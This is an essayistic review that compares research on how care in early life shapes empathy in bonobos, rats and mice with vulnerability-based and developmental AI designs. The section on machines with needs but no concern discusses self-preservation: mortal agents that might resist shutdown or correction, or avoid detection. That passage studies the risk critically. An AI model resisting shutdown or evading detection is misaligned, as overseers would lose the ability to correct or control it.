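The orphans had suffered more than the loss of a mother. Kordon, Webb and colleagues (2024) write in *Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos* that hunters had probably killed most of their mothers in front of them, and that many had then been malnourished and mistreated. De Waal also attributes the orphans' difficulties to trauma in *Young apes manage emotions like humans, study says* (2013). Most orphans reached the sanctuary at about two to five years old, so their mothers had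 cared for them at first, and human substitutes cared for them later. The comparison therefore combines the effects of losing a mother with those of terror and hunger, but it may also understate the effect of having no care at all.

Kordon and colleagues followed the sanctuary's bonobos over ten years and studied consolation in 61 of them. Young mother-reared bonobos consoled more than young orphans. The mother-reared bonobos consoled less as they grew up, while the orphans consoled at a steady, low rate throughout, so the two groups overlapped at older ages. The analysis left out contact between mothers, offspring and siblings and allowed for how close each pair was, so a shortage of friends is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the difference between the young animals.

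The orphans sometimes consoled others, so they were not indifferent. Kordon and colleagues suggest that a young orphan may avoid fights because she has no mother to back her up. That would make her cautious rather than unconcerned. But this explanation does not account for why older orphans with established friendships still consoled so little.

The mother-reared bonobos were the offspring of orphans. They consoled others more than other juveniles did, even though their mothers were probably poor examples to follow, which suggests that young bonobos do not learn to console mainly by watching their mothers do it. Their mothers also coped far better than Harlow's isolated females, perhaps because they had been cared for in their first years.

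### Whom do rats set free?

Researchers can avoid the problem of trauma by changing only which animals a rat has lived with. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014), in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, did this with a task in which one rat can release another:

1. The experimenters shut a rat in a narrow, clear tube in the middle of an arena. The tube's door could be opened only from outside.
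2. They put a second rat in the arena, where it could move freely, for an hour.
3. If the free rat had not opened the door after 40 minutes, an experimenter opened it halfway so that the trapped rat could get out.
4. They repeated this every day for 12 days. A rat counted as an "opener" if it opened the door on two days in a row and at least three times in all.

The free rats were all male Sprague-Dawleys, a white laboratory strain. The trapped rats were either Sprague-Dawleys or Long-Evans rats, which have black markings.

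| Strain the free rat had lived with | Trapped rat | Openers |
|---|---|---|
| Sprague-Dawley | Its Sprague-Dawley cagemate | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Sprague-Dawley | A Sprague-Dawley stranger | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Long-Evans, as an adult | Its Long-Evans cagemate | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Sprague-Dawley only | A Long-Evans stranger | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Long-Evans for two weeks, then Sprague-Dawley | A Long-Evans stranger | 8 of 12 (67%) |
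| Long-Evans from birth | A Long-Evans stranger | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Long-Evans from birth | A Sprague-Dawley stranger | 1 of 8 (13%) |

Overall, 34 of 47 rats (72%) learned to free a rat of a strain they had lived with, while 5 of 24 (21%) learned to free one of an unfamiliar strain. Rats were as ready to free a stranger as a cagemate if they knew the stranger's strain. Living with a single Long-Evans rat for two weeks was enough to get most of them to free other Long-Evans rats.

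To create the last two groups, the researchers moved newborn Sprague-Dawley pups into Long-Evans litters. After about six days, before the pups' eyes had opened, they removed all but one of these pups from each litter. The remaining pups grew up with Long-Evans mothers and littermates and did not meet their own strain again until the test at two months. Most freed Long-Evans strangers, but only one freed a Sprague-Dawley. He had spent longer with another Sprague-Dawley pup than any of the others had, and was the only one who had been with one after his eyes opened.

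Which rats the animals freed depended on which rats they had lived with. Fostered Sprague-Dawleys did not free other Sprague-Dawleys, although their bodies and needs were alike. Sharing a vulnerability was therefore not enough to make the rats help, since any of them could be trapped and all would probably have found it distressing.

The fostered groups were small. The researchers report a *p*-value of 0.04 for the difference between five openers and one, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.12 (calculated here). Chance is a much less likely explanation for the contrast with ordinary Sprague-Dawleys, 10 of 12 of which freed strangers of their own strain (*p* of about 0.005). But the fostered rats were also more anxious. They spent 33 seconds of each minute in the corners of an open arena, compared with 25 for the others, and those that opened the door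 took longer to start.

Every rat in the experiment had been raised by a mother and had lived with a companion, so the results also show more about whom rats help than about whether they help at all. Two weeks with one Long-Evans rat had about the same effect as being raised among them, so the effect seems to have come from familiarity, not from being looked after. Living with other rats may even narrow a readiness to help that young rats already have. *In search of prosociality in rodents* (2024) describes work by Breton and colleagues in which adolescent rats, unlike adults, shared as much with outsiders as with their own group.

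### Do mice comfort others if they grow up alone?

In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, Lee, Lu and Zuo (2026) randomly assigned mice to live alone or in groups from weaning, at 21 days, with as much food as they wanted. They distressed a mouse by holding it in a tight tube for half an hour, then put it in another mouse's cage for 15 minutes.

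Mice raised in groups groomed a stressed mouse more than an unstressed one, and the grooming made the stressed mouse less anxious. Mice that had lived alone until adulthood groomed both mice little and did not favor the stressed one. Two weeks alone right after weaning had the same effect, and at least two months of company afterwards did not clearly reverse it. In a separate test, group-reared mice spent more time beside a stressed mouse than an unstressed one, while mice isolated after weaning showed no preference.

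Adult mice that had spent two weeks alone still preferred to be near the stressed mouse, but did not groom it more. Mice can therefore notice another mouse's distress without acting on it, much as people can have cognitive empathy without concern.

All these mice had a mother for their first three weeks, so the study tests the effect of having no companions rather than of growing up without a mother. The groups were also small. The mice that returned to company still tended to groom stressed mice more than unstressed ones (*p* = 0.11), so they may have partly recovered.

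The result for adults is less certain, because *Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making* (2025) reports that adult mice kept alone for at least a week groomed strangers that had received electric shocks. Isolation may even have encouraged this grooming, but the evidence for that is a comparison with group-housed mice in other studies. The type of stress and the length of isolation also differed from those in the study by Lee and colleagues.

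The idea that receiving care leads animals to give it also has some support. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (2026) cites earlier research in which receiving help made individuals more likely to help the original helper or others. Individuals could help the original helper to get more help in return, so helping others is better evidence of concern.

### Are these animals showing concern?

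When a rat opens the door, both rats stay in the arena for the rest of the hour, so the rat that opened it gains a companion. Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that rats may free each other for this companionship. If rats prefer the company of strains they know, a desire for company would explain the results with different strains as well as concern would.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reply that their earlier experiments had ruled out social contact as the motive. They also point out that the rats rarely fought with those they freed, but we would expect the same of a rat looking for company. If company is the motive, the task does not measure concern, and the fostering result is not evidence about whether shared needs produce concern.

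Grooming could also benefit the groomer. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note that researchers have questioned whether rodents help others in order to avoid being alarmed themselves or to prepare for a threat. The first motive resembles that of the child who comforts a crying boy to stop the noise. The group-reared mice in the study by Lee and colleagues stayed near the stressed mouse when they could have moved away, which counts against that motive. They might still have been trying to find out what had frightened it.

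Behavior that benefits another animal is not necessarily motivated by concern for it. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* (2025) gives the example of the cleaner fish, which removes parasites from other fish to eat them.

Bonobos that console a victim might be placating an animal that could attack them next. Clay and de Waal found no convincing evidence of this overall, but bystanders were more likely to console an adult victim that had already turned on another bonobo, when placating it would be most useful. Kordon and colleagues suggest that consoling others may also help young apes learn about social life and make friends. If so, a young orphan who keeps away from a screaming companion may be as concerned about other bonobos as a mother-raised one is, but less confident around them.

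## Do AI designs based on vulnerability leave out the history of being cared for?

Some neuroscientists and AI researchers think that a machine will care about people only if it can itself be harmed. They propose building machines that must maintain themselves and can fail to do so, an approach called vulnerability-based design. This resembles the view that a child's own needs are enough to make her care about others. The studies of children and rats give that view little support.

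A child has needs and also a history of being looked after, or not, by particular people. If that history helps children develop concern for others, a machine with needs but no such history may lack something important, unless its designers have provided a substitute.

### What do the designers propose?

The idea goes back to Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, two neuroscientists at the University of Southern California. Their paper *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019) starts from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their bodies within the narrow range of conditions they need to survive. Man and Damasio suggest that a machine with a similar process might acquire something like feelings, which would signal how well it was doing and so give it a reason to act.

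Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes Man and Damasio's proposal for a vulnerable robot. A scratch does little harm to a metal robot, so they suggest soft materials with sensors inside, which would let a robot detect a cut in its "skin" and repair it. Deep learning would connect what happens outside the robot with changes inside it. The robot could then find its own ways to stay intact, without engineers writing a rule for every danger.

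Having needs of its own gives a robot reasons to look after itself, but not yet to look after anyone else. Man and Damasio recognise this and propose two rules for robots, "feel good" and "feel empathy", of which the needs supply only the first. They argue that an "obligatory link" between a robot's feelings and those of others would make it behave ethically.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, made the case more urgently in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argued that work on artificial empathy encourages sociopathic behaviour by concentrating on recognising feelings and responding suitably, because a machine can work out that someone is suffering without the suffering mattering to it. They proposed building machines that are vulnerable and have affective as well as cognitive empathy.

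Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's university, reports that he has since received a US patent for his approach. Certain internal variables would represent the machine's "integrity" or "health". Good actions would keep them steady and undesired ones would disrupt them. Damasio says that an empathic AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

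A robot's battery does not run down because someone nearby is crying. An engineer has to design the robot so that hurting a person upsets its internal balance, and that design works much like a rule against hurting people.

### Could care grow out of mortality alone?

A more ambitious version tries to do without the added link. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, a paper they revised in 2026, derive care from what it is like to have a body that can break down. They borrow two terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, "being-in-the-world" and "being-towards-death". The argument has five steps:

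1. The agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its motors and the system that chooses its actions.
2. Without effort it drifts towards states from which it cannot recover. An agent that faces such states is mortal.
3. To avoid them for a long time, it does best to keep many options open. The researchers call this empowerment, the capacity to influence a variety of future states.
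4. Other agents can widen or narrow its options, so it often benefits from keeping them able to act.
5. The agent has no fixed boundary between itself and the world. It can come to treat as part of itself whatever is reliably coordinated with it, including other agents, and then it maintains them too.

The fourth step gives the agent a reason to keep others useful. This is not yet empathic concern, since a farmer has the same reason to maintain a tractor. Anything closer to concern has to come from the fifth step, where the self widens to include others.

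Christov-Moore and colleagues mention eldercare among the uses for such machines. A man with advanced dementia needs concern more than most people do, but he may act unpredictably and can do little to extend a robot's options. A self that widens towards reliable partners would therefore be slow to include him. Preston's evolutionary account of human concern, in which the urge to help is strongest towards the helpless, predicts roughly the opposite.

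Christov-Moore and colleagues present their argument as a possible path to care. They ran no experiment themselves and cite one by Yoshida and Man as the most directly relevant evidence.

### How did Yoshida and Man test this?

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, simulated pairs of homeostatic agents, which are trained to keep internal variables such as energy within a safe range. They took the idea from experiments in which brown capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it.

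In the simplest simulation, one agent, the "possessor", has food and the other, the "partner", can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step a High agent has a 10% chance of becoming Low, and it stays Low until it gets food. The possessor can eat, which makes its own energy High, or pass the food, which makes the partner's energy High. A run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps.

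The possessor learns from a number that Yoshida and Man call its drive, *D*, which is larger the further the agent is from its preferred state. In this simulation *D* = −ln *P*, where *P* is 0.95 for High energy and 0.05 for Low. The drive is therefore about 0.05 when the agent is High and 3.00 when it is Low. The agent's reward is the fall in its drive from one step to the next, multiplied by a constant β:

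reward = β × (*D* before − *D* after)

Leaving the Low state gives a reward of about 2.94β, and entering it gives a penalty of the same size. Staying in the High state gives no reward.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor:

- None: it senses only its own energy.
- Cognitive: it also observes the partner's energy.
- Affective: it does not observe the partner's energy, but its drive includes half of the partner's drive.
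- Full: it observes the partner's energy, and its drive includes half of the partner's drive.

Including the partner's drive is an example of homeostatic coupling, in which one agent's internal state depends directly on another's. The formula is *D* = *D*(possessor) + *w* × *D*(partner), with the weight *w* set at 0.5. The table shows the effect on the possessor's drive, calculated here from the published values.

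| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Drive without coupling | Drive with coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| High | Low | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Low | High | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Low | Low | 3.00 | 4.49 |

Suppose the possessor is High and the partner is Low. Without coupling, passing the food cannot reduce the possessor's drive, and it carries a 10% risk of the possessor becoming Low. The expected reward for passing is −0.29β, so eating is better. With coupling, feeding the partner reduces the possessor's drive from 1.55 to 0.08. Allowing for the same risk, the expected reward is about 1.18β, so passing is better.

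The trained agents behaved accordingly. Over 20 training runs per version, possessors without coupling rarely passed food, whether or not they could observe the partner's energy, and the runs stayed short. Possessors with coupling kept both agents going for long periods, up to a limit of 2,000 steps. They passed food very often if they could not observe the partner's energy, and more selectively, when the partner was Low, if they could.

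### Did the result hold when agents had to fetch food?

In the second simulation, the possessor moves along a line of five positions, with the food at one end and the partner at the other. Energy is now continuous. It falls by 0.003 per step, and a meal adds 0.1. The ideal level is zero, the drive is the square of the distance from it, and a run ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1. A meal provides enough energy for about 33 steps, and delivering food and walking back takes about ten, so the possessor has enough time to feed both.

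In the third simulation, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can collect, eat and pass food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and needs the other to feed it. Occasional accidents also leave an agent stranded. Only coupled agents learned to help in either simulation. In one sequence from the field, a stranded agent recovers when the other fetches food for it.

A follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), made the task more realistic by removing the possessor's direct access to the partner's energy. Each agent had an outward "expression", five numbers that depended on its energy. The possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the partner's expression. The table shows how long both agents survived on the line, averaged over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

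| What the possessor had | Steps survived after learning to read expressions | Steps survived without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the partner's expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Saw the partner's estimated energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Saw the partner's expression, with coupling | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
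| Saw the partner's estimated energy, with coupling | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at zero energy and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps. The uncoupled pairs lasted about that long, which suggests that the possessors let their partners starve.

This simulation closely matches the argument that needs are enough, which holds that a child knows from her own pain what is wrong with a crying boy. The possessors also used their own states to work out the partner's, but without coupling this knowledge did not lead them to help.

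Coupled possessors also helped somewhat when they had not learned to read expressions. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and could not fully explain it. Even an inaccurate estimate of the partner's energy may change enough when the partner eats to make feeding the partner worthwhile.

### What does the coupling add?

The reward formula shows why coupling works. Putting the coupled drive into it and rearranging gives:

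reward = β × (fall in the possessor's drive) + 0.5β × (fall in the partner's drive)

The coupled possessor receives half of the reward its partner would receive for recovering. Yoshida and Man describe the coupling as a tie between two bodies, but in their simulations it is mathematically the same as rewarding the possessor for the partner's welfare, so we would expect the agents to help.

In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) designed an agent by hand, without training, and included its partner's energy shortfall in the calculation of the agent's own state before it chose an action. The agent scored possible actions only by their effect on itself. It passed food when this coupling was on, and stopped when Sanyal switched the coupling off or gave the agent a false signal about the partner's energy.

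In Sanyal's simplest task, the agent switched from eating food to passing it when the coupling weight reached about 0.91. In a corridor task with low energy costs, a weight of 0.25 was enough, but with medium or high costs the agent failed to rescue its partner at any weight up to 1. Coupling can therefore give an agent a reason to help without making it able to help in time.

Sanyal notes that observation had no effect in his model because he had not let it influence the agent's score, and he says that it might support helping in richer systems. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe a possible case. Their agent aimed to keep its future actions and states as varied as possible. When the researchers included another agent, a "pet", in the states that the first agent represented, the first agent gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move more, although nobody had told it to help.

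The pet's movements presumably counted towards the variety that the agent was maximising, so here too a designer's choice linked the agent to the pet. Such an agent might ignore whether the pet is in pain.

### Do these experiments test the argument from mortality?

The agents in Yoshida and Man's experiments had needs and could die, but needs alone did not lead them to help. This is evidence against the simplest version of vulnerability-based design. It is weaker evidence against the argument by Christov-Moore and colleagues, which depends on agents looking far ahead, because Yoshida and Man's agents had little reason to do so.

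In the field simulation, an uncoupled agent could benefit from rescuing its partner if the partner later rescued it. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and training discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a rescue after its next accident would be worth, on average, only about 5% as much as an immediate one (calculated here). The partner's death ended the run for both agents, but a well-fed agent earned nothing by staying alive, because its reward came only from reducing its drive.

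A fair test would give the agents longer time horizons, a reward for survival and frequent need of each other, without any coupling. If they then helped partners who could help them in return, this would support the fourth step of the argument, that helping benefits the helper. To support the fifth step, they would also have to help a partner who could never return the help.

Christov-Moore and colleagues say that the coupling result shows how extending the boundary of the self to include others facilitates care. But the researchers extended that boundary themselves, by adding half of the partner's drive to the formula, so the experiment does not show that an agent would extend it on its own, as the theory requires.

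### Does anyone in this literature mention upbringing?

The papers on coupling and mortality give no role to infancy, upbringing or being cared for, and neither do the abstracts of the 2019 and 2023 papers. Three passages come close to giving them one.

According to Science News' account of Man and Damasio's proposal, a robot that people keep charged and in good repair "has no need to worry about its own self-preservation" and so has no need for feelings. In this account, being looked after is a reason robots lack feelings, whereas in attachment theory it allows a child to turn her attention to others.

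The emphasis on vulnerability and the emphasis on being cared for conflict less than they seem to. A well-cared-for child is still hungry several times a day and is then fed, whereas a robot that its engineers keep in perfect condition never needs anything. Atzil and colleagues think infants become interested in people through this repeated experience of need and care, and they would also expect little from a creature that never lacked anything. However, Man and Damasio's robot learns to repair itself rather than learning, as an infant does, that another person will help.

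Christov-Moore and colleagues come close to including a history of care in another way. Their agent's self widens to include those who have proved reliable, which depends on past experience with them. They also note that social animals quickly identify with others who mimic or synchronise with them, which recalls Feldman's work on mothers and infants. But they describe partners who coordinate with each other, whereas an infant can offer almost nothing in return for the care she receives.

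Sanyal says that his model has no learning or autobiographical memory, and he names "developmental sociality" as a possible later goal. Nothing that happens to his agent in one run changes how it treats its partner in the next, so it cannot have a relational history.

In Yoshida and Man's field simulation, a stranded agent may get food from its partner. But the weight each agent gives its partner's drive is fixed at 0.5, so an agent that others have fed many times gives its partner the same weight as one that has never been fed.

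### The objection from relational history

The evidence about children suggests an objection to vulnerability-based design:

1. All children have needs.
2. Children who grow up without steady care show less concern for others, on average, than children who have it.
3. So having needs is not enough to produce ordinary concern.
4. Vulnerability-based designs give machines needs without the care.
5. So these designs will probably not produce ordinary concern in machines.

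Children's needs differ from those of the simulated agents. A newborn cannot feed herself, while the possessor has food or can walk to it. Most of these agents therefore lack the kind of needs that lead to a relationship with a caregiver. Children in the worst institutions had the greatest unmet needs, so if vulnerability alone made people caring, we might expect them to be especially caring.

It is less certain that children without steady care show less concern for others. They seem colder on average, but hunger and abuse could explain part of this, and many of them score in the ordinary range. The evidence supports the claim that they show somewhat less concern on average, which is enough for the objection, but it does not support the claim that concern requires care.

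If care does make that difference, having needs is not enough to produce concern for others, unless needs did produce it and hunger or fear then damaged it. This is possible, but it makes the view that needs are enough harder to test, because any child who lacks concern can be counted as damaged.

The designs do supply needs without caregiving, but some also connect the machine directly to others. Man and Damasio add an obligatory link to the feelings of others, and Yoshida and Man add half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. The objection assumes that machines must develop concern from their own needs, but these machines do not have to. Christov-Moore and colleagues do try to derive care for others from needs, so the objection applies most directly to their design.

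The objection also assumes that a machine must acquire concern the way a child does. Designers can program into a machine what a child has to inherit or learn, but if they program in the concern itself, they can no longer say that vulnerability produced it.

### Is need at least necessary?

The designers could reply that having needs is necessary for concern, even if it is not sufficient. A creature that has never lacked anything might not understand what is bad about hunger, and it would risk nothing by helping. The evidence about children is consistent with this claim but cannot be used to test it, because every child has needs.

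The simulations could test this reply, but their formulas do not support it. If we remove the possessor's own drive and keep the coupling, the possessor can earn a reward only by feeding the partner. It would then have no reason to eat and would help at least as much as before. In both Yoshida and Man's model and Sanyal's, the agent's own need competes with helping, and coupling has to be strong enough to outweigh that need.

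Needs are more useful in the 2025 experiment, where the possessor learned to read the partner's expression by reading its own. This supports the narrower claim that having needs can help an agent recognise them in others, which is a form of cognitive empathy. Engineers could also train a machine to read faces without giving it any needs.

Defenders of vulnerability-based design might say that help is not really care if the helper gives up nothing to provide it. Crable similarly writes that sociopaths learn to respond to others' emotions without feeling anything, and that this hardly prevents them from doing harm. But this reply replaces a claim about what causes machines to help with one about what we should call care. A patient who needs a glass of water may not mind whether the robot that brings it also feels thirst.

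### Could coupling stand in for a history of care?

A better reply is that coupling does for machines what upbringing does for children. If designers have already made another's distress matter to a machine, nobody needs to teach it that this distress matters. A fixed weight on that distress could also be more reliable than upbringing, because neglect could not reduce it. Unlike the abused toddlers in Main and George's study, a coupled agent has no frightening past to overcome.

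This reply is strong if we only want help, but less convincing if we want empathic concern, because coupling resembles personal distress. The partner's trouble raises the agent's own drive, and the agent acts to reduce that drive. Yoshida and Man open both papers by saying that the suffering of others often causes us personal distress and makes us feel compelled to help.

Psychologists separate concern from personal distress by testing whether people still help when they can easily leave. Yoshida and Man's agents had no way to escape the coupling. Suppose the possessor had a third action that permanently disconnected it from the partner's drive. With a Low partner, disconnecting would reduce the possessor's drive from 1.55 to 0.05, while feeding the partner would reduce it to 0.08. Disconnecting would also stop later rises in the partner's drive from affecting it. Under the formula, the possessor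 would therefore do better to disconnect, just as an undergraduate who mainly wants to end his own discomfort would do better to leave the room.

This is why Man and Damasio's word "obligatory" matters. In a small simulation, designers can make the link to others' feelings impossible to cut, but a capable robot that has to read people's faces might reduce its distress by looking elsewhere or avoiding the ward where patients are in pain. The designers would have to prevent each escape, although the robot's needs were meant to spare them from foreseeing everything. According to Science News, Man and Damasio hoped that a robot's values would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed", but the link to others' feelings is extrinsically designed.

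A history of being cared for may help a child bear another person's distress. On the emotion regulation account, a child whose parents have often soothed her can stay near a crying boy without needing to escape. A fixed coupling weight makes an agent share its partner's distress but does not give it this ability. Designers could in principle add it, perhaps by limiting how far a partner's distress can raise the agent's drive, but none of the designs in these papers includes it.

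### Does care matter so little that designers can ignore it?

The designers could also point out that differences in care explain little of the variation in concern for others among ordinary children. If parents matter so little, perhaps that concern comes mostly from evolution, and designers who build in a coupling are supplying what evolution produced in humans.

The small effect of parenting gives this reply little support, because a machine with no caregiver is unlike a child in an ordinary home.

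A more serious possibility is that humans evolved a readiness to help that upbringing only adjusts. A machine with a built-in coupling might then need little more than adjustment. But an inherited readiness can still depend on experience, as Harlow's isolated monkeys suggest, so the comparison with evolution supports the designers only if their coupling works without such experience. It does in the simulations, but those have only one partner, one kind of distress and one way to relieve it.

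### What if a machine gets the needs but not the concern?

Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that "an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction". They answer that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily if they share our priorities. They also expect mortal agents to be cautious about irreversible actions.

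That caution could make a robot less likely to do something disastrous, but it would also apply to the robot's own shutdown. They define a state as terminal if the agent can no longer act or recover on its own, even if someone outside could repair it. A robot using this definition might treat being switched off as the most irreversible event. Crable notes that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to avoid detection, and a mortal agent would face something like that threat constantly.

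Whether vulnerable machines would be safer depends on whether concern for others follows from need. Man and Damasio say a robot with feelings would not be dangerous provided it also had empathy. In the simulations, the agents looked after themselves without any coupling, but they looked after others only when the designers added it. If the same is true of more capable machines, a design that relies on need alone would produce self-preservation and might never produce concern for others.

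## Could a machine be raised to care?

The agents in the vulnerability-based designs have needs but no childhood. Other researchers have tried to give machines something like one by building robots that start out knowing very little and learn from people who respond to them.

The idea of raising a machine goes back at least to 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to imitate an adult's. The program would learn from instruction, rewards and punishments. Turing wanted it to become intelligent, not kind, and his proposal includes teaching but nothing like a parent comforting a hurt child.

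### Can a robot develop from emotional contagion to concern?

Researchers in developmental robotics build robots that acquire skills step by step, partly to study how infants do it. In *Towards Artificial Empathy* (2015), Minoru Asada, a developmental roboticist at Osaka University, points out that designers usually specify how a robot should show empathy in particular situations, so its empathy does not extend to new ones. He proposes that robots instead develop empathy through interaction with people, in roughly the order he thinks humans do.

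| Stage | What the agent feels or understands | What it needs to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | It catches another's emotion without knowing what caused it | A body that automatically copies others' movements and expressions |
| Emotional empathy | It shares the other's emotion and knows whose it is | A distinction between itself and others |
| Cognitive empathy | It works out what the other feels or thinks | The ability to take another's perspective |
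| Sympathy and compassion | It understands the other's distress but has a different feeling of its own | Control over its own emotions |
| Envy and schadenfreude | It feels the opposite of what the other feels | More control, and a sense of who belongs to its own group |

Asada uses "sympathy" to mean something close to empathic concern. In his account, it develops after the distinction between self and other, much as in Hoffman's, although Davidov and colleagues found signs of concern in three-month-old infants.

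In this account, the infant at first treats the caregiver's actions as her own. Through turn-taking games, such as passing a ball back and forth, she learns that someone else is acting, and when to wait. The caregiver helps a lot to begin with, then gradually less. Asada also suggests that being helped teaches a child to take another's perspective. If her father helps her reach a toy from behind her, then from beside her and then face to face, she sees the same goal from several angles and can learn that these are views of one action.

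He describes one robot, built by Watanabe and colleagues, that learned part of this from a person:

1. Something happens to the robot that changes its internal state, for instance by making it "pleased".
2. The robot shows this state on its face.
3. The caregiver copies the expression and exaggerates it, as parents do with babies.
4. The robot links the caregiver's expression with the state it was in at that moment.
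5. Later, the robot sees a similar expression on the caregiver's face, and its own state and expression change to match.

Asada regards this as a step from emotional contagion to emotional empathy. The robot depended on its caregiver in a way that Yoshida and Man's agents did not. It could not have learned to read faces from someone who never responded to it, and a caregiver who smiled whenever it was displeased would have taught it to misread smiles. This matches the idea that infants learn about emotions from parents who mirror them.

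But the robot only learned to match feelings. No robot that Asada describes reached the stage of sympathy, and he wrote in 2015 that there was not yet a computational model of the whole process. Sympathy requires an agent to understand another's distress and feel something different from it, and so does schadenfreude. Emotional control therefore makes concern possible, but Asada's account does not explain why a child or robot that has it would feel sorry for a crying boy rather than amused by him. He says that envy and schadenfreude depend on whom the agent sees as a rival, which suggests that its attitude to the other person has to come from something other than emotional control.

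### What do attachment robots compute?

At the University of Hertfordshire, Antoine Hiolle, Lola Cañamero and their colleagues built robots around Bowlby's idea that a caregiver is a secure base from which a child explores. *Why should you care?* (Hiolle and Cañamero, 2008) described a robot that looked for comfort when its learning became unstable. The group's *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions* used a fuller version in AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a children's play mat with colourful toys.

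The robot's only important internal variable is arousal, which measures how unfamiliar its surroundings are. At each step it does the following:

1. It reads a colour from the centre of its camera image, three distances and four touch sensors.
2. Two small neural networks process these readings. One tries to recall a matching pattern, and the other sorts the pattern into a category.
3. It calculates arousal as (surprise + adjustment) / 2. Surprise is the difference between what it senses and what it recalls, and adjustment is how much the second network had to change.
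4. If arousal has been low for a while, it turns to find something new. If arousal is moderate, it stays still and learns. If arousal stays high, it moves its head to look for a human face. It barks when arousal rises sharply.
5. Being stroked or seeing a face lowers its arousal.

An experimenter tested whether care made a difference by answering the robot's every call in ten runs and only stroking it a few times at the start of ten others. Each run lasted ten minutes. Average surprise was 0.35 in the runs with answered calls and 0.65 in the others, so the robot recalled its surroundings much better with a responsive caregiver. The adjustment score differed far less (0.60 compared with 0.64).

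Hiolle and colleagues explain that the robot could not learn properly while it was searching for someone. This resembles the idea that a frightened child has little attention to spare, but the designers had programmed the robot to stop and search when its arousal was high, and to calm down when stroked. The experiment therefore shows that the design works as intended, but not whether children work the same way.

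The result also hardly counts as attachment. Any face calms the robot, so it has no bond with a particular person. The researchers deliberately left out fear of strangers and distress at separation because studying how care affects learning did not require them. After the session, the robot keeps only its memory of the toys. It has learned nothing about the person who stroked it and cannot detect whether that person is upset.

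In the team's second experiment, 21 adults at the London Science Museum spent three minutes with each of two versions of the robot. The effect of comfort halved after about 14 steps in the "needy" version and about 138 in the "independent" one (calculated here from the published settings), so the needy robot asked for help more often. People enjoyed being with the needy robot more and found it easier to interact with. They also said they were more willing to help it, but this difference is borderline. The researchers report *p* < 0.05, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.054.

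In this experiment, the robot's needs affected the people. This recalls Hrdy's argument that infants who were good at attracting care were more likely to survive. The experiment gives no reason to think that a needy robot will itself care about anyone.

In the earlier experiments, a caregiver who answered every call was no better than one who never answered, because in both cases the robot eventually learned everything on the mat and kept turning in a "bored state". Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero therefore designed a humanoid robot that asks for more or less help depending on how the person has responded (*Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness*, 2014). It explores coloured objects on a table by stepping sideways, and if nobody comes when its arousal is high, the arousal slowly falls on its own.

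This robot comes closer to having a relational history, because the way someone treats it affects its later behavior, much as a child with an avoidant attachment seeks less comfort. But this history changes how often the robot asks for help, not whether it helps others.

The 2014 paper also describes computer simulations by Petters in which an infant agent has variables for anxiety and warmth. Depending on how sensitive its simulated carer was, the agent developed patterns of behaviour that seem to correspond to Ainsworth's. This suggests that simple rules can produce secure and insecure behaviour under different care. Like the robots, these agents received care but never gave it.

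### Could a robot learn right and wrong from people?

In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (2016), Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues go further and propose robots that learn to be moral. They reject fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because a robot would need a perfect understanding of each situation to apply them. Their robot would start with values that come from its own body, maintained by internal variables and simulated hormones, and develop them by interacting with people. It would also need to read emotions, learn by watching, recognise causes, predict consequences and infer goals.

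In the central example, a robot watches one person hit another, and the victim cries out. If the robot detects a negative reaction, it lowers the value it gives to hitting, as though it had done the hitting itself. It should then feel something like anger or compassion and step in.

This plan includes both needs and an upbringing, which most of the other designs lack. But the designers decide that another's negative reaction, such as a cry after being hit, should lower the value of an action. This is close to the coupling that Yoshida and Man added by hand. Upbringing then teaches the details, such as which actions make people cry.

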